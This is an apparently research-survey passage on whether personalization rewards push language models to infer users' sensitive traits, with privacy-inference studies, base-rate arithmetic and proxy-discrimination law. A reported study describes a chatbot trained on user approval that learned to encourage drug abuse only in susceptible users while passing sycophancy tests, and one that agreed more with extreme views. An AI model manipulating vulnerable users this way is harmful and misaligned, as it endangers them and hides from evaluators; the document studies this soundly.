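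Much of this improvement probably has little to do with knowing the user. In the main test, the simulated user always opened with "Hello", which gave the trained model almost no information about the user, yet its first reply already scored 62.16. The judging instructions favoured brief, conversational replies and included an example of a long, informative answer that deserved zero for sounding like an article. Training may mostly have taught the model to chat in the expected style. The rise from 62.16 at the first turn to 79.73 at the tenth is better evidence that it learned about its users.

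Zhao and colleagues also tried each reward alone. With only the reply reward, the average score was 66.19, so most of the improvement did not require the profile reward. With only the profile reward, the average was 45.54, and the score fell from 41.89 at the first turn to 37.84 at the tenth. Recording more about the user did not by itself lead the model to use that information in its replies.

A 70-turn test suggests that the model filled in the profile mostly with what users told it and inferred little beyond that. The profile score rose from 9.26 after the first turn to 52.54 after the fiftieth, approaching the share of the profile that the user had explicitly revealed. The score is an average, however, so the model may have guessed some entries correctly and missed others that users had stated. Zhao and colleagues nonetheless warn that such methods may infer political views or health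 conditions without the user's consent.

Training can reward a model for including sensitive traits in a user summary even if the reward doesn't specify any traits. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback fits one reward model to the choices of all users. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also gives the reward model a summary of the user's preferences, characteristics and past conversations. Reinforcement learning trains the summarizer alongside the reward model to write summaries that help predict which responses each user will value. This improved accuracy by 11 to 77% over a standard reward model. Because the summarizer is rewarded for helping prediction, it has an incentive to include a user's religion or illness to the extent that it predicts their choices. But the summary is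 ordinary text, so users and auditors can read it.

A system can optimize a user profile for prediction without training a model. In *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement*, Wu (2026) prompts a language model to describe a user, predict the user's behaviour and revise the description when the prediction fails. In a test on 100 Reddit authors, the method predicted decisions with 61.0% accuracy, compared with 58.0% without personalization, a gap that could easily be chance in a sample this small. Because the model's weights never change, an evaluator who examined only the training objective would miss that the revisions favour keeping any trait that reduces prediction errors.

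### Rewarding answers that fit unstated preferences

Users rarely give an assistant a list of their preferences. Someone who asks for help with an email about dinner plans may incidentally reveal what they like to eat. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a dataset around such clues in *PERSONAMEM-V2*. Its 1,000 fictional users vary in race, gender and sexual orientation and have physical and mental health histories. Together they have more than 20,000 preferences, most of them implied by conversations about other tasks.

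Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on a mixture of multiple-choice and open-ended tasks in which a user asks a new question at the end of a long conversation history. In the multiple-choice version, the model chooses from four reasonable answers, only one of which suits this user. In the open-ended version, three copies of GPT-5-Chat judge whether the model's answer reflects the correct preference. The reward depends on matching the preference and never directly on identifying the user's race or health.

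The trained model answered 53.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat and 25% for random guessing. On open-ended questions it scored 56.0%, against 46.2% for GPT-5-Chat. None of the test users had appeared in training, so the model's ability to find preferences in conversations generalized to new users. The scores do not measure whether it also inferred more about who the users were.

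The dataset contains a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes. The researchers generated a preference for a fictional user, then showed only the preference to a language model and asked what sort of person would hold it. They labelled the preference stereotypical if the guess resembled the fictional user and anti-stereotypical if it described the opposite sort of person.

Six OpenAI models, tested without any of this training, chose the right answer 48.9% of the time for stereotypical preferences, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for anti-stereotypical ones. The conversations always contained evidence of the user's preference, so a model that relied only on this evidence should do about equally well on all three, if the questions were otherwise equally difficult. Jiang and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the models relied on assumptions about populations rather than on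 the individual's behaviour.

They give no such breakdown for the model they trained, so reinforcement learning could have either strengthened or weakened its reliance on stereotypes, depending on the training examples. If stereotypical preferences outnumber anti-stereotypical ones, guessing the user's group helps the model choose an answer. If the two balance exactly, guessing doesn't help on average, and the model does better by reading what the user wrote. A developer can therefore change the incentive to infer a trait by changing the mix of users, while keeping the same reward formula.

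Models may also attribute facts to the wrong person. The OpenAI models were right only 17.5% of the time, below chance, on questions that required them to distinguish someone else's preferences from the user's. The same mistake in a conversation about a relative's illness would add the relative's condition to the system's profile of the user.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a version that keeps a written memory of about 2,000 tokens. It reads the history in chunks, rewrites its memory after each one, and then answers the question from that memory alone. This version scored 55.2% on multiple-choice questions and 60.7% on open-ended ones, better than the version that read the whole history.

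The model decides what to keep in memory before it sees the question, so it does best to store facts that could help with many possible requests. A published extract from one memory includes the user's interest in cooking and photography, and a mild pollen allergy that explains why the user avoids grassy places. The allergy is health information, and here it has an obvious use. But the same reward would favour keeping a more sensitive diagnosis if it predicted enough of the user's later preferences.

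### Training on users' approval

Training a model to win user approval does not require a user profile or a list of preferences. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of the model, labelled especially positive and negative ones, and used the labels to update the model.

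In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs. Most users rewarded good advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. The chatbot received background information implying that users in this minority were gullible or overly dependent on it, and that the others were independent. Even when the minority made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

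Suppose, as a simplification, that susceptible users approve only of encouragement and all others approve only of good advice. A model that gives everyone good advice gets approval 98% of the time. It can reach 100% by encouraging the susceptible users instead. That gain of two percentage points was enough to change the model's behaviour, at least when the cue was clear.

The model had behaved well in almost all of these settings before this training, which is good evidence that the training caused the change. Williams and colleagues also gave the trained model two descriptions that differed only in the user's character traits. It responded differently to them, so it had learned to use those traits as a cue. The change was hard to detect from averages because the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

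The study provides much less evidence about how models infer traits. The description supplied the evidence of susceptibility, so the model did not have to infer it from faint signs such as word choice. Williams and colleagues report that their results hold even when the model is not told that these users are gullible, but the model would still need some other cue to tell the groups apart. Susceptibility itself determined which answers earned approval, so it was the target of the incentive rather than an unrelated trait the model learned incidentally.

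In a separate setting, users revealed their political opinions, a sensitive trait, in their questions. The model already tended to agree with users, and training made it agree more strongly, even with extreme views. But the model could agree with an opinion evident from the question without making a broader guess about the person. To detect a broader guess, an evaluator would have to check whether the model also changed its answers on topics the user had not raised.

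Williams and colleagues point out an important difference between feedback from users and feedback from paid annotators. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will score its answer, so it can only learn what appeals to annotators on average. When the person in the conversation also gives the feedback, whether that person is a user or an annotator, any cue about them may help predict the score. An evaluator should therefore check both what the feedback measures and whether it comes from the person in the conversation.

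### The missing measurement

None of these experiments tested whether a predictive reward makes a model better at inferring traits it was not trained to predict. No public study appears to have compared this ability in a base model and its tuned version, or tracked it across training checkpoints.

Rewarding a model for suiting the user might lead it to notice every cue about the user's identity. It might also teach the model to ask questions or find preferences in the conversation, which would make demographic guesses less useful.

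Comparisons between released models, such as the audit by Panda and colleagues, cannot settle the question because the models differ in many aspects of their training. Shai and colleagues followed hidden states through training, but those states governed the tokens that their small transformers had to predict.

Researchers could run a first test on existing models from the experiments in this section. In each case, they would measure a trait that the existing results do not cover.

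| Experiment | Models to compare | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, exercise task | Supervised model, ordinary reinforcement learning, curiosity bonus | The 15 attributes that do not affect the recommendation |
| Zhao and colleagues | Original model, profile reward only, reply reward only, both | A trait with no field of its own, such as religion |
| Jiang and colleagues | Supervised model and the same model after reinforcement learning | Race or sexual orientation, when the question concerns neither |
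| Williams and colleagues | Original model and the model trained with 2% susceptible users | Age or gender, which the feedback did not depend on |

Such comparisons would be informative but not conclusive, because further training may make a trait easier to read even if the reward gives no reason to infer it. For example, a model that has seen thousands more conversations may represent all aspects of users more clearly. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers need a second run with the same additional training but without the reward.

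### A comparison that would isolate the effect

Researchers could start two training runs from the same checkpoint and train each for the same number of steps on conversations with the same users. One run would reward answers that suit each user's preferences. The other would reward general quality, as scored by a judge who knows nothing about the user. Neither reward would include the trait of interest, such as religion.

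The researchers should then repeat both runs with a second population of simulated users. In the first population, people of different religions tend to have different preferences, so religion helps predict the reward in the user-specific run. In the second, the researchers assign the same preferences at random, so religion doesn't help predict the reward. The second population is needed because a user-specific reward might make a model attend more closely to everything about its users, including traits that never improve its score.

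The researchers should test all the models on the same conversations, which should contain cues to religion but not state the preferences used in training. In the first population, a stated preference is itself a proxy for religion, so conversations that included one would reveal more about religion and make the comparison unfair. The researchers should also train a new probe on each model's activations, using the same examples each time, because a tuned model may store the same information in a different form.

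The following numbers are invented to show how to read the results. The example has two religious groups of equal size, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Population | Probe accuracy before training | After training on general quality | After training on the user-specific reward | Effect of the user-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion predicts preferences | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
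| Religion is unrelated to preferences | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.02 |

In the first population, comparing the model before and after training on the user-specific reward would show an increase of 0.11. Subtracting the 0.02 increase that also occurred in the run that rewarded general quality leaves an effect of 0.09. The second population suggests that another 0.02 comes from closer attention to users in general. The remaining 0.07 depends on whether religion helps the model earn its reward, and is the best estimate of the incentive's effect.

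With 1,000 test conversations, the standard error would be about 0.01 for each accuracy in the table and about 0.02 for the difference between two of them. An effect of 0.09 would stand out, but one of 0.02 could be noise. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs, which can produce different models because of random choices made during training, so the researchers would need to repeat each of the four runs several times.

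The cues in the test conversations must be neither too obvious nor too faint. If the wording makes the trait obvious, the probe will be nearly perfect before training, leaving no room for its accuracy to increase. Garg's word counts showed that the synthetic conversations Chen and colleagues used had this problem. If the cues carry almost no information, no reward can improve the inference. The researchers can check for both problems by training a separate classifier on the text to estimate roughly how much any model could recover.

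To test whether the model had also begun to act on the trait, the researchers would have to run matched pairs through the same four sets of models and compare the changes in their answers. They should also repeat the test on conversations with real people who have reported the trait. Language models that simulate users tend to exaggerate and stereotype demographic cues, so an incentive that has a large effect in simulation may have a much smaller one when the evidence is weak.

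## Estimating what ordinary messages and online traces reveal

A model can't accurately infer more about a user than its inputs reveal. Before examining the model, an auditor can therefore estimate the upper limit on accurate inference, which is how well the best possible predictor could recover a trait from the kind of messages the assistant receives. Nobody can build a perfect predictor, so researchers train or prompt the best one they have and test it on people whose traits they know. The trait is at least as recoverable as this test shows, and a stronger predictor may later raise the estimate.

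### Facebook Likes

The best-known early estimate used Facebook Likes, which users click to endorse musicians, products or causes. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) studied 58,466 US volunteers who shared their Likes and profiles through a Facebook application. The volunteers averaged 170 Likes each.

The researchers built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and entered a 1 for each Like the user had clicked. The table was nearly all zeros, so they used singular value decomposition to compress the columns into 100 components, each a weighted combination of Likes that tend to occur together. They then fitted a regression that predicted each trait from the components, and tested it on users left out of the fitting. For a few traits with less data, they used 30 components.

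| Distinction | AUC |
|---|---|
| African American or Caucasian American | 0.95 |
| Male or female | 0.93 |
| Gay or straight, among men | 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 |
| Gay or straight, among women | 0.75 |
| Parents together or separated before the user was 21 | 0.60 |

For traits measured on a scale, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.75 for age, 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for satisfaction with life.

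Fewer than 5% of users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay group, so the predictions relied on popular Likes such as Britney Spears, which reveal little individually but more in combination. The labels were rough, because Kosinski and colleagues took sexual orientation from the "Interested in" field of the profile and judged ethnicity from profile pictures.

### Why 0.88 does not mean right 88% of the time

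AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a predictor scores a randomly chosen person with the trait higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. An AUC of 0.88 means that, given one gay man and one straight man chosen at random, the predictor would score the gay man higher 88% of the time.

Outside such a test, the predictor sees one person at a time instead of a matched pair, and most people don't have the trait. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a later review, obscures this difference when it reports that Likes predict sexuality, ethnicity or political attitudes "in more than 80% of the cases". Only 4.3% of the men in the Facebook sample were labelled gay, so a program that called every man straight would be right 95.7% of the time but identify none of the gay men.

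The share of people who have a trait is its base rate. Take a trait with a base rate of 5%, and a predictor with a sensitivity of 80% (it flags 80% of the people who have the trait) and a specificity of 80% (it correctly passes over 80% of those who don't). Among 1,000 users, 50 have the trait, and the predictor flags 40 of them. It also flags 190 of the other 950. The probability that a flagged user has the trait is therefore:

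P(trait | flag) = 40 / (40 + 190) ≈ 0.17

So a positive guess is right about 17% of the time, although the predictor is right about 80% of all users.

The prediction of men's sexual orientation from Likes was probably close to this case. If the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.88 allows a sensitivity and specificity of about 80% each. At a base rate of 4.3%, a guess that a man is gay would then be right about 15% of the time. With a stricter threshold that flagged only 1% of straight men, the predictor would still find about a quarter of gay men, and roughly half of the men it flagged would be gay. An advertiser or a hostile government that needs to identify only some of the people in a group could therefore be right much more than 15% of the time.

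An unreliable guess about a trait can still increase a system's predictive reward. Evidence that raises the probability of a trait from 5% to 17% can improve a prediction of what the user will say or like, even though most users who provide such evidence don't have the trait.

### Who is in the sample

By 2018 researchers had also tried to infer personal traits from tweets, blogs, phone records and many other digital traces. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (Hinds and Joinson, 2018) reviewed 327 such studies covering 14 attributes. Accuracy often reached 80% for gender and 70% for age. There is much less evidence for traits that people may have stronger reasons to hide. Only nine of the studies predicted health, eight religion and seven sexual orientation, compared with 241 for gender.

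Some of these figures depend heavily on who took part. In one study from the review, Cohen and Ruths correctly predicted the political orientation of 91% of US politicians on Twitter, 84% of users who stated their orientation in their profiles, and 68% of users who only mentioned politics often. Hinds and Joinson report that accuracy fell to 11% when a classifier trained on politicians was tested on that last group. That is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two parties, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but a classifier clearly can't be assumed to work on people unlike those it was trained on. Most published accuracies came from users who had announced their politics, so they are likely to be too high for everyone else.

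*Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) involved another kind of selection. It surveyed 7,180 US Facebook users and kept 2,623. Most of the others had failed an attention check, but 1,580 were excluded because they had too few Likes or had written too little. Those who remained had written more than 18,000 words each on average. Their Likes predicted income with a correlation of 0.27, their status updates with 0.41, and the two together with 0.43.

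A correlation of 0.43 accounts for about 18% of the variation in income. If predicted and actual incomes (on a logarithmic scale) follow bell curves, a person predicted to be in the top half is actually there about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Age, gender, ethnicity, education, industry and the average income of the person's postcode predicted income about as well, with a correlation of 0.42. Adding personality scores and the Facebook data to these raised the correlation only to 0.49. If an assistant already has a user's job, education and postcode, the user's writing style may therefore add little to its estimate of income.

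### Language models that need no training for the task

All of these methods fit the predictor to a set of people whose traits are known. *Beyond Memorization* showed that general language models don't need such a set. Staab and colleagues had nine models guess eight attributes from the comments of 520 Reddit users. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 inferred from a comment about waiting for a "hook turn" at an intersection that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre.

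GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right for 97.8% of the labels for sex, 86.2% for location, 78.3% for age and 62.5% for income, though income had only 40 labels. The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers. After a commercial tool removed places, dates, names and similar details, GPT-4 still guessed location correctly roughly 55% of the time.

The labelling makes these figures look better than they would for a typical user. The researchers read the profiles and recorded each attribute they could work out, sometimes with the help of a search engine. They kept only the labels they were at least "quite certain" of. That left 1,066 labels, about a quarter of the possible 4,160 (eight attributes for each of 520 people). The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with a careful human reader when that reader was confident about the attribute, and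 don't cover the other three-quarters. The comments also came from forums chosen because they were likely to contain personal information.

*Language Models Model Us* avoided this problem by using dating profiles in which people had stated their own traits. From about 300 words of essay text, GPT-3.5 identified gender correctly 86% of the time, against 50% for always guessing the more common one. It identified sexual orientation correctly 67% of the time, but always guessing "straight" would have been right 93% of the time. Adjusting the model's probabilities to match how often they were correct made them more informative than the population average, so the essays probably carried some information about orientation that wasn't apparent from the raw answers. On student essays about set topics, accuracy on gender was 80%, about ten percentage points lower than on the dating profiles in the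 same comparison.

Simple classifiers can sometimes predict personal traits from text without a language model. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained such classifiers on over a million Reddit comments. Gender, country and age were easier to predict than personality type, but for all four traits the classifiers did better than always guessing the largest group. Because the researchers had first searched for promising combinations of forum and trait, their averages overstate what an arbitrary comment reveals.

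Personality has been harder to infer from other data too. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three language models transcripts of interviews with US adults who had also completed a personality questionnaire. No correlation between the models' guesses and the questionnaire results exceeded 0.27. The models gave nearly the same answers when asked again, so their consistency did not indicate accuracy. Researchers at ETH Zurich trained a model on the chats of 668 ChatGPT users, and Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports accuracy of up to 60%. That would be modest if the model chose between two levels of a trait, but more impressive if it chose among five.

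Much of the evidence on health comes from invented users. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model's first guess was right for 76.5% of 2,166 attributes from 240 synthetic conversations, and its ranked list included the right answer for 94.3%. But the conversations had disclosed these attributes, sometimes in plain words, so the test measured the model's ability to collect what users say more than its ability to guess what they leave out.

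### ChatGPT histories from four countries

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) provides the closest evidence to an assistant's ordinary use. The study paid people to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and analyzed 1,057 users who had also reported their demographics: 456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan. The donated histories contained 1.24 million user messages, 34.5% of which included personal information. Half of the users revealed something personal within the first 14% of their history.

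The researchers wanted to know what a model could still infer without such disclosures. They had an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, flag messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity (for example, "I am a single mom of two"), and removed those messages. They then told the same model that it was an expert demographic predictor and asked it to infer each user's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

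The prompt required the model to name one of two genders and one of four age brackets, with no option to leave the answer blank. So the experiment, like the studies of Likes and Reddit comments, measured capability. An assistant that is only helping the same user with a loan application may make no such guess.

The table reports weighted F1 scores, which average each group's F1 in proportion to the group's size. The trained classifier used word frequencies, style, topics and sentiment.

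| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Trained classifier | Llama, first 5% of the history | Llama, whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

For country and gender, most of the improvement over the baseline came from the first 5% of each message history. But with 1.24 million messages from just over a thousand people, 5% of an average history is still dozens of messages. This may be one reason the results look so much better than those of Neplenbroek and colleagues, whose model used only a single conversation.

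The gender result looks less dramatic when measured by plain accuracy. The model was correct for 76% of users, but always guessing "male" would have been correct for 66%. On age, the model barely beat the trained classifier.

The high score for country is also less surprising because the filter did not disguise the language a user wrote in, and Portuguese points to Brazil in a sample like this one. Mentions of currencies and local topics could also have survived the filter, and the paper is unclear about whether the researchers removed place names before the test. A word-counting classifier should spot Portuguese easily, so its score of 0.52 suggests that a better classifier could have closed some of the gap.

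#### Who the model got wrong

Accuracy differed widely between groups, which the averages don't show. The model correctly identified the gender of 89% of men but only 50% of women. It classified 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. It identified the correct country for 95% of Indian users, 75% of Nigerians and 53% of Pakistanis. Of the 200 users whose country it got wrong, it placed 113 in the United States or the United Kingdom.

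Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations for its guesses and found four recurring assumptions. The model treated technical subjects as a sign that the user was male, technical skill as a sign of a Western country, fluent English as a sign of the United States, and contemporary interests as a sign of youth. Such explanations are weak evidence of what caused a guess, but the pattern of errors fits all four assumptions.

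More text did not always improve accuracy. For Brazilians, accuracy in inferring their country fell from 94% with a quarter of the message history to 81% with all of it. An ideal predictor would do no worse on average with more evidence, so this drop must come from the model or how it processed the history. The figures can't be the upper limit on what these messages reveal. Zaman and Garimella note that a stronger model might recover more, although one trained to refuse such requests might appear to recover less.

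The sample also limits the findings. Participants came from a crowdworking platform and were younger, more comfortable with technology and more fluent in English than their countries' populations. The platform recorded gender only as male or female.

#### Chats compared with searches and videos

A group of 212 Indian participants also donated their Google and YouTube histories, so the researchers could test the same model on four records of the same people. The table again gives weighted F1 scores.

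| Record | Age bracket | Gender | Religion | Education | Monthly income | Voting preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Google searches | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| YouTube searches | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| YouTube videos watched | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

ChatGPT histories were the best source for age, education and voting preference, and searches were better for the other three traits. YouTube searches revealed religion most clearly because people look up prayers, rituals and translations of scripture.

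The scores for gender are high mainly because 174 of the 212 participants were men. Always guessing "male" would give a weighted F1 of 0.74. The model identified 53% of the women from their ChatGPT histories and 61% from their Google searches, a difference of only three people. The scores for religion could be high for the same reason. If 80% of the participants were Hindu, for example, always guessing "Hindu" would score 0.71, the same as the model scored from ChatGPT histories. The results support the view that chats are about as revealing as older kinds of tracking, but the sample is too small to show which source reveals more about each trait.

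### Being exposed and being misread

A guess about a trait can expose something the user chose not to share or, if it is wrong, lead a system to treat the user as someone else. In the base-rate example, the predictor exposes 40 people and wrongly attributes the trait to 190, but neither number can be worked out from the 80% accuracy figure alone.

Exposure and misclassification harm different people. In Zaman and Garimella's sample, a young male programmer in India was easy to identify, while a woman asking similar questions was likely to be mistaken for a man. A more accurate predictor would misclassify fewer women, but only by exposing more of them, so higher accuracy is not in itself good for users.

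A wrong prediction can do the same damage as a right one. Kosinski and colleagues describe a US retailer that predicted pregnancies from shopping records and sent customers pregnancy-related offers. Vouchers for prenatal vitamins could put an unmarried woman in danger from her family whether or not she was pregnant.

Users seem to recognize that both wrong and correct inferences can harm them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own histories. The participants were more often curious than distressed. When an inference made them uncomfortable, it was usually because it misrepresented them, or because it was correct but they wanted it hidden or thought the system didn't need it. Some wanted errors corrected, while others accepted a correct inference but wanted to restrict who could use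 it.

### Setting the limit for a particular assistant

Published figures are a poor substitute for testing a classifier on the kind of input the assistant receives. If the assistant sees one request at a time, the auditor should test single requests. If it keeps a memory, the auditor should test months of conversation, along with anything else the system receives, such as an account name or location. The test users should resemble the people the assistant serves and should have reported the trait themselves. No user's messages should appear in both the training and the test data, or the classifier may learn to recognize individuals rather than the trait.

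An auditor benefits from trying both a trained classifier and a strong language model and keeping the better result, because either may miss cues that the other finds. The auditor should compare that result with the score for always guessing the largest group, and report precision and recall for each group. For a rare trait, precision at several thresholds is more useful than accuracy.

Auditors can also use the estimate to check later probe results, because a probe can't recover more about a user than the model's input contains. If a probe beats the auditor's text classifier on the same users, the most likely explanations are that the classifier was too weak or that the probe's test was flawed.

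A low limit rules out accurate inference, and with it most exposure, but the assistant may still misread its users.

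## Why withholding a trait does not stop a model from using it

Fairness through unawareness is the policy of leaving a protected attribute out of a model's inputs and treating the result as fair for that reason. A bank following this policy would delete the race column from its records before training a model to predict who will repay a loan.

Withholding a trait is appealing partly because it is simple. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) calls this approach, known as unawareness, the simplest definition of fairness and says it is easy to guarantee, since the developer only has to show that the attribute is not among the inputs. The policy also matches legal rules against disparate treatment, which *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes as a US term for intentional discrimination and for decisions explicitly based on protected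 attributes. A company that never uses its customers' religion or ethnicity also has no need to collect that information.

### What remains after the column is gone

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) made an early and influential case against withholding sensitive traits from a model, a policy they called "fairness through blindness". They discuss a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups using their browsing history, location and shopping. A credit card company then used the groups to decide which card to show each visitor. Such a system doesn't need a field for race or sex, because the rest of the data may contain the same information, a problem known as redundant encoding. The information can be spread across months or years of online activity, so that no single item reveals it. Dwork and colleagues argued that deleting the "sex" and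 "Interested in" fields from a Facebook profile would almost certainly not hide that a user was gay. The predictions Kosinski and colleagues later made from ordinary Likes support this argument.

A small calculation shows how weak cues add up. Suppose users belong to two equally large groups, A and B, and a system looks for ten cues, each of which appears in the histories of 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Finding a cue multiplies the odds that the user is in group A by 1.5 (the cue's likelihood ratio), and not finding it divides the odds by 1.5. Finding one cue therefore raises the probability that the user is in group A from 50% to 60%.

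If a user shows seven of the cues and lacks three, and the cues are independent within each group, the odds become:

1.5⁷ / 1.5³ = 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06

The probability that the user is in group A is then 5.06 / 6.06, or about 0.84. Deleting one of the seven cues lowers the probability only to 0.77. If the system guessed the more likely group for every user, it would be right about 73% of the time with ten such cues and 98% of the time with a hundred.

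Real cues overlap, so they usually add less than this. Ten cues that all come from one hobby may provide little more information than one. The result also depends on how common group A is. If only 5% of users belonged to it, the same seven cues out of ten would raise the probability to just 21%.

As in the book example, a model can use the trait in this way without estimating it. If the two groups repay loans at different rates, training gives the cues weights that reproduce much of the effect the deleted column would have had on the model's predictions.

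### Proxies that work because they track the trait

A trait that can be recovered from the data is not always useful to the system. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, explain when an optimizing system will tend to use a recoverable trait. They start from disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that looks neutral but harms one protected group more than others. Proxy discrimination is a special case in which the practice is useful to the company at least partly because of that unequal effect.

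Their main example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a particular Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Its members are relatively likely to have a family connection to these cancers, which is presumably why membership predicts claims. The insurer is therefore discriminating by proxy on genetic information. The higher price also falls disproportionately on African Americans, but this is ordinary disparate impact, because race is probably not what makes membership predictive.

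Comparing people who share the trait tells the two apart. Membership of the Facebook group would probably not predict claims among people with the same genetic risk, but it would still predict them among people of the same race.

Prince and Schwarcz's central argument is about traits they call directly predictive, whose predictive power no permitted data captures more directly. Training searches for any correlation that reduces error, whatever the reason for it. If the law bans a directly predictive trait, training will tend to find variables that correlate with it. Banning the obvious proxies too only shifts the search to less obvious ones. An insurer's model without genetic test results or family history might use television viewing, spending habits and location data instead. Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination "virtually inevitable" under these conditions.

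The word "inevitable" fits some traits much better than others. It fits the gene for Huntington's disease, because people with the relevant variant almost always develop the disease and no other variable helps to predict it. A model that is not given the test result can improve its predictions only by finding signs of that result, such as visits to a support group's website.

Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, so sex helps predict car insurance claims as long as insurers cannot measure care. Suppose that 5% of careful drivers and 15% of careless ones make a claim each year, and that 70% of women and 50% of men are careful. The claim rate is then 8% for women and 10% for men, and a model without data on driving can predict claims better by finding proxies for sex. Now suppose that a device in the car measures how carefully each person drives. If sex predicts claims only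 because it predicts care, it adds nothing to this measurement, and the incentive to find proxies for it disappears. Women still pay less on average, which is ordinary disparate impact, but a careful man pays the same as a careful woman.

Prince and Schwarcz accept this point and expect better driving data to reduce reliance on sex. They describe proxy discrimination as "hardly inevitable" when a trait only stands in for something measurable. Their example is a job that requires height, where inferring an applicant's sex would not improve a model's predictions if the data already included the applicant's height. Many traits fall between these cases. Sex predicts life expectancy partly through smoking, which an insurer can measure, and partly through biological differences for which sex may be the only available measure.

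Even when a withheld trait is directly predictive, the strength of a model's tendency to use it through proxies depends on the data. A model can't use proxies that its data doesn't contain, and it may not learn weak ones from a small training set.

### When predictions are less equal than the data

Proxy discrimination carries an existing difference between groups into a model's predictions. A model can also enlarge a difference or create a new one. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) calls this introduced unfairness. To measure it, the paper takes the gap between two groups' average predictions and subtracts the gap between their average outcomes in the training data. A positive result means the model has added to the gap.

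In one example, a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a hiring test. Its only input is whether each applicant's degree is in maths or statistics. Among the applicants, 80% of men have a maths degree and 80% of women have a statistics degree. Applicants with maths degrees pass 51% of the time and those with statistics degrees pass 49% of the time, so the pass rate is 50.6% for men and 49.4% for women, a gap of 1.2 percentage points.

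The gap between the predictions for men and women depends on how training scores predictions. Under squared error, the model does best to predict the true probabilities, 0.51 and 0.49, and the average predictions for men and women also differ by 0.012. Under all-or-nothing loss, which counts each prediction as right or wrong, it does best to predict that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. It then predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 0.6. With equal numbers of men and women, these predictions are right 51% of the time, only one percentage point more than predicting that everyone will pass.

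The model has no incentive to guess gender here, because gender adds no information about the result once the degree is known. By Prince and Schwarcz's definition this is not proxy discrimination, since a degree would predict the result equally well among men alone. It would count as proxy discrimination under a test proposed by Swisher (2026) in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, where the law presumes discrimination whenever a system's output reveals too much about a protected attribute, as measured by mutual information. In Swisher's example, a hiring model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. Its output carries 0.278 bits of information about race, well above a suggested limit of 0.1 bits. The hiring test under all-or-nothing loss produces the same 80% and 20% rates, so it would get the same score. Swisher's measure can detect a large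 disparity without anyone having to explain it, but it can't show that a model benefited from inferring the trait.

In another of Ashurst and colleagues' examples, information about gender does help the model. It predicts who will pass the final test of a music course from an earlier test that is biased against women. Men and women are equally talented and equally likely to pass the final test. But all talented men pass the early test, compared with 90% of talented women, while 5% of untalented people of either gender pass it. So every man who fails the early test lacks talent, but some women who fail it are talented. Without information about gender, the model has to treat both failures alike. Even under squared error, its average prediction is 0.04 lower for women, although the final results are equal. Gender would make the early test a better predictor, so the model has an incentive to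 use proxies for it.

#### What giving the model the trait can fix

Ashurst and colleagues prove that giving the model the sensitive attribute removes any incentive to enlarge the gap, provided that the best possible prediction under the loss is the expected outcome given the inputs. Squared error and log loss meet this condition, but all-or-nothing loss doesn't.

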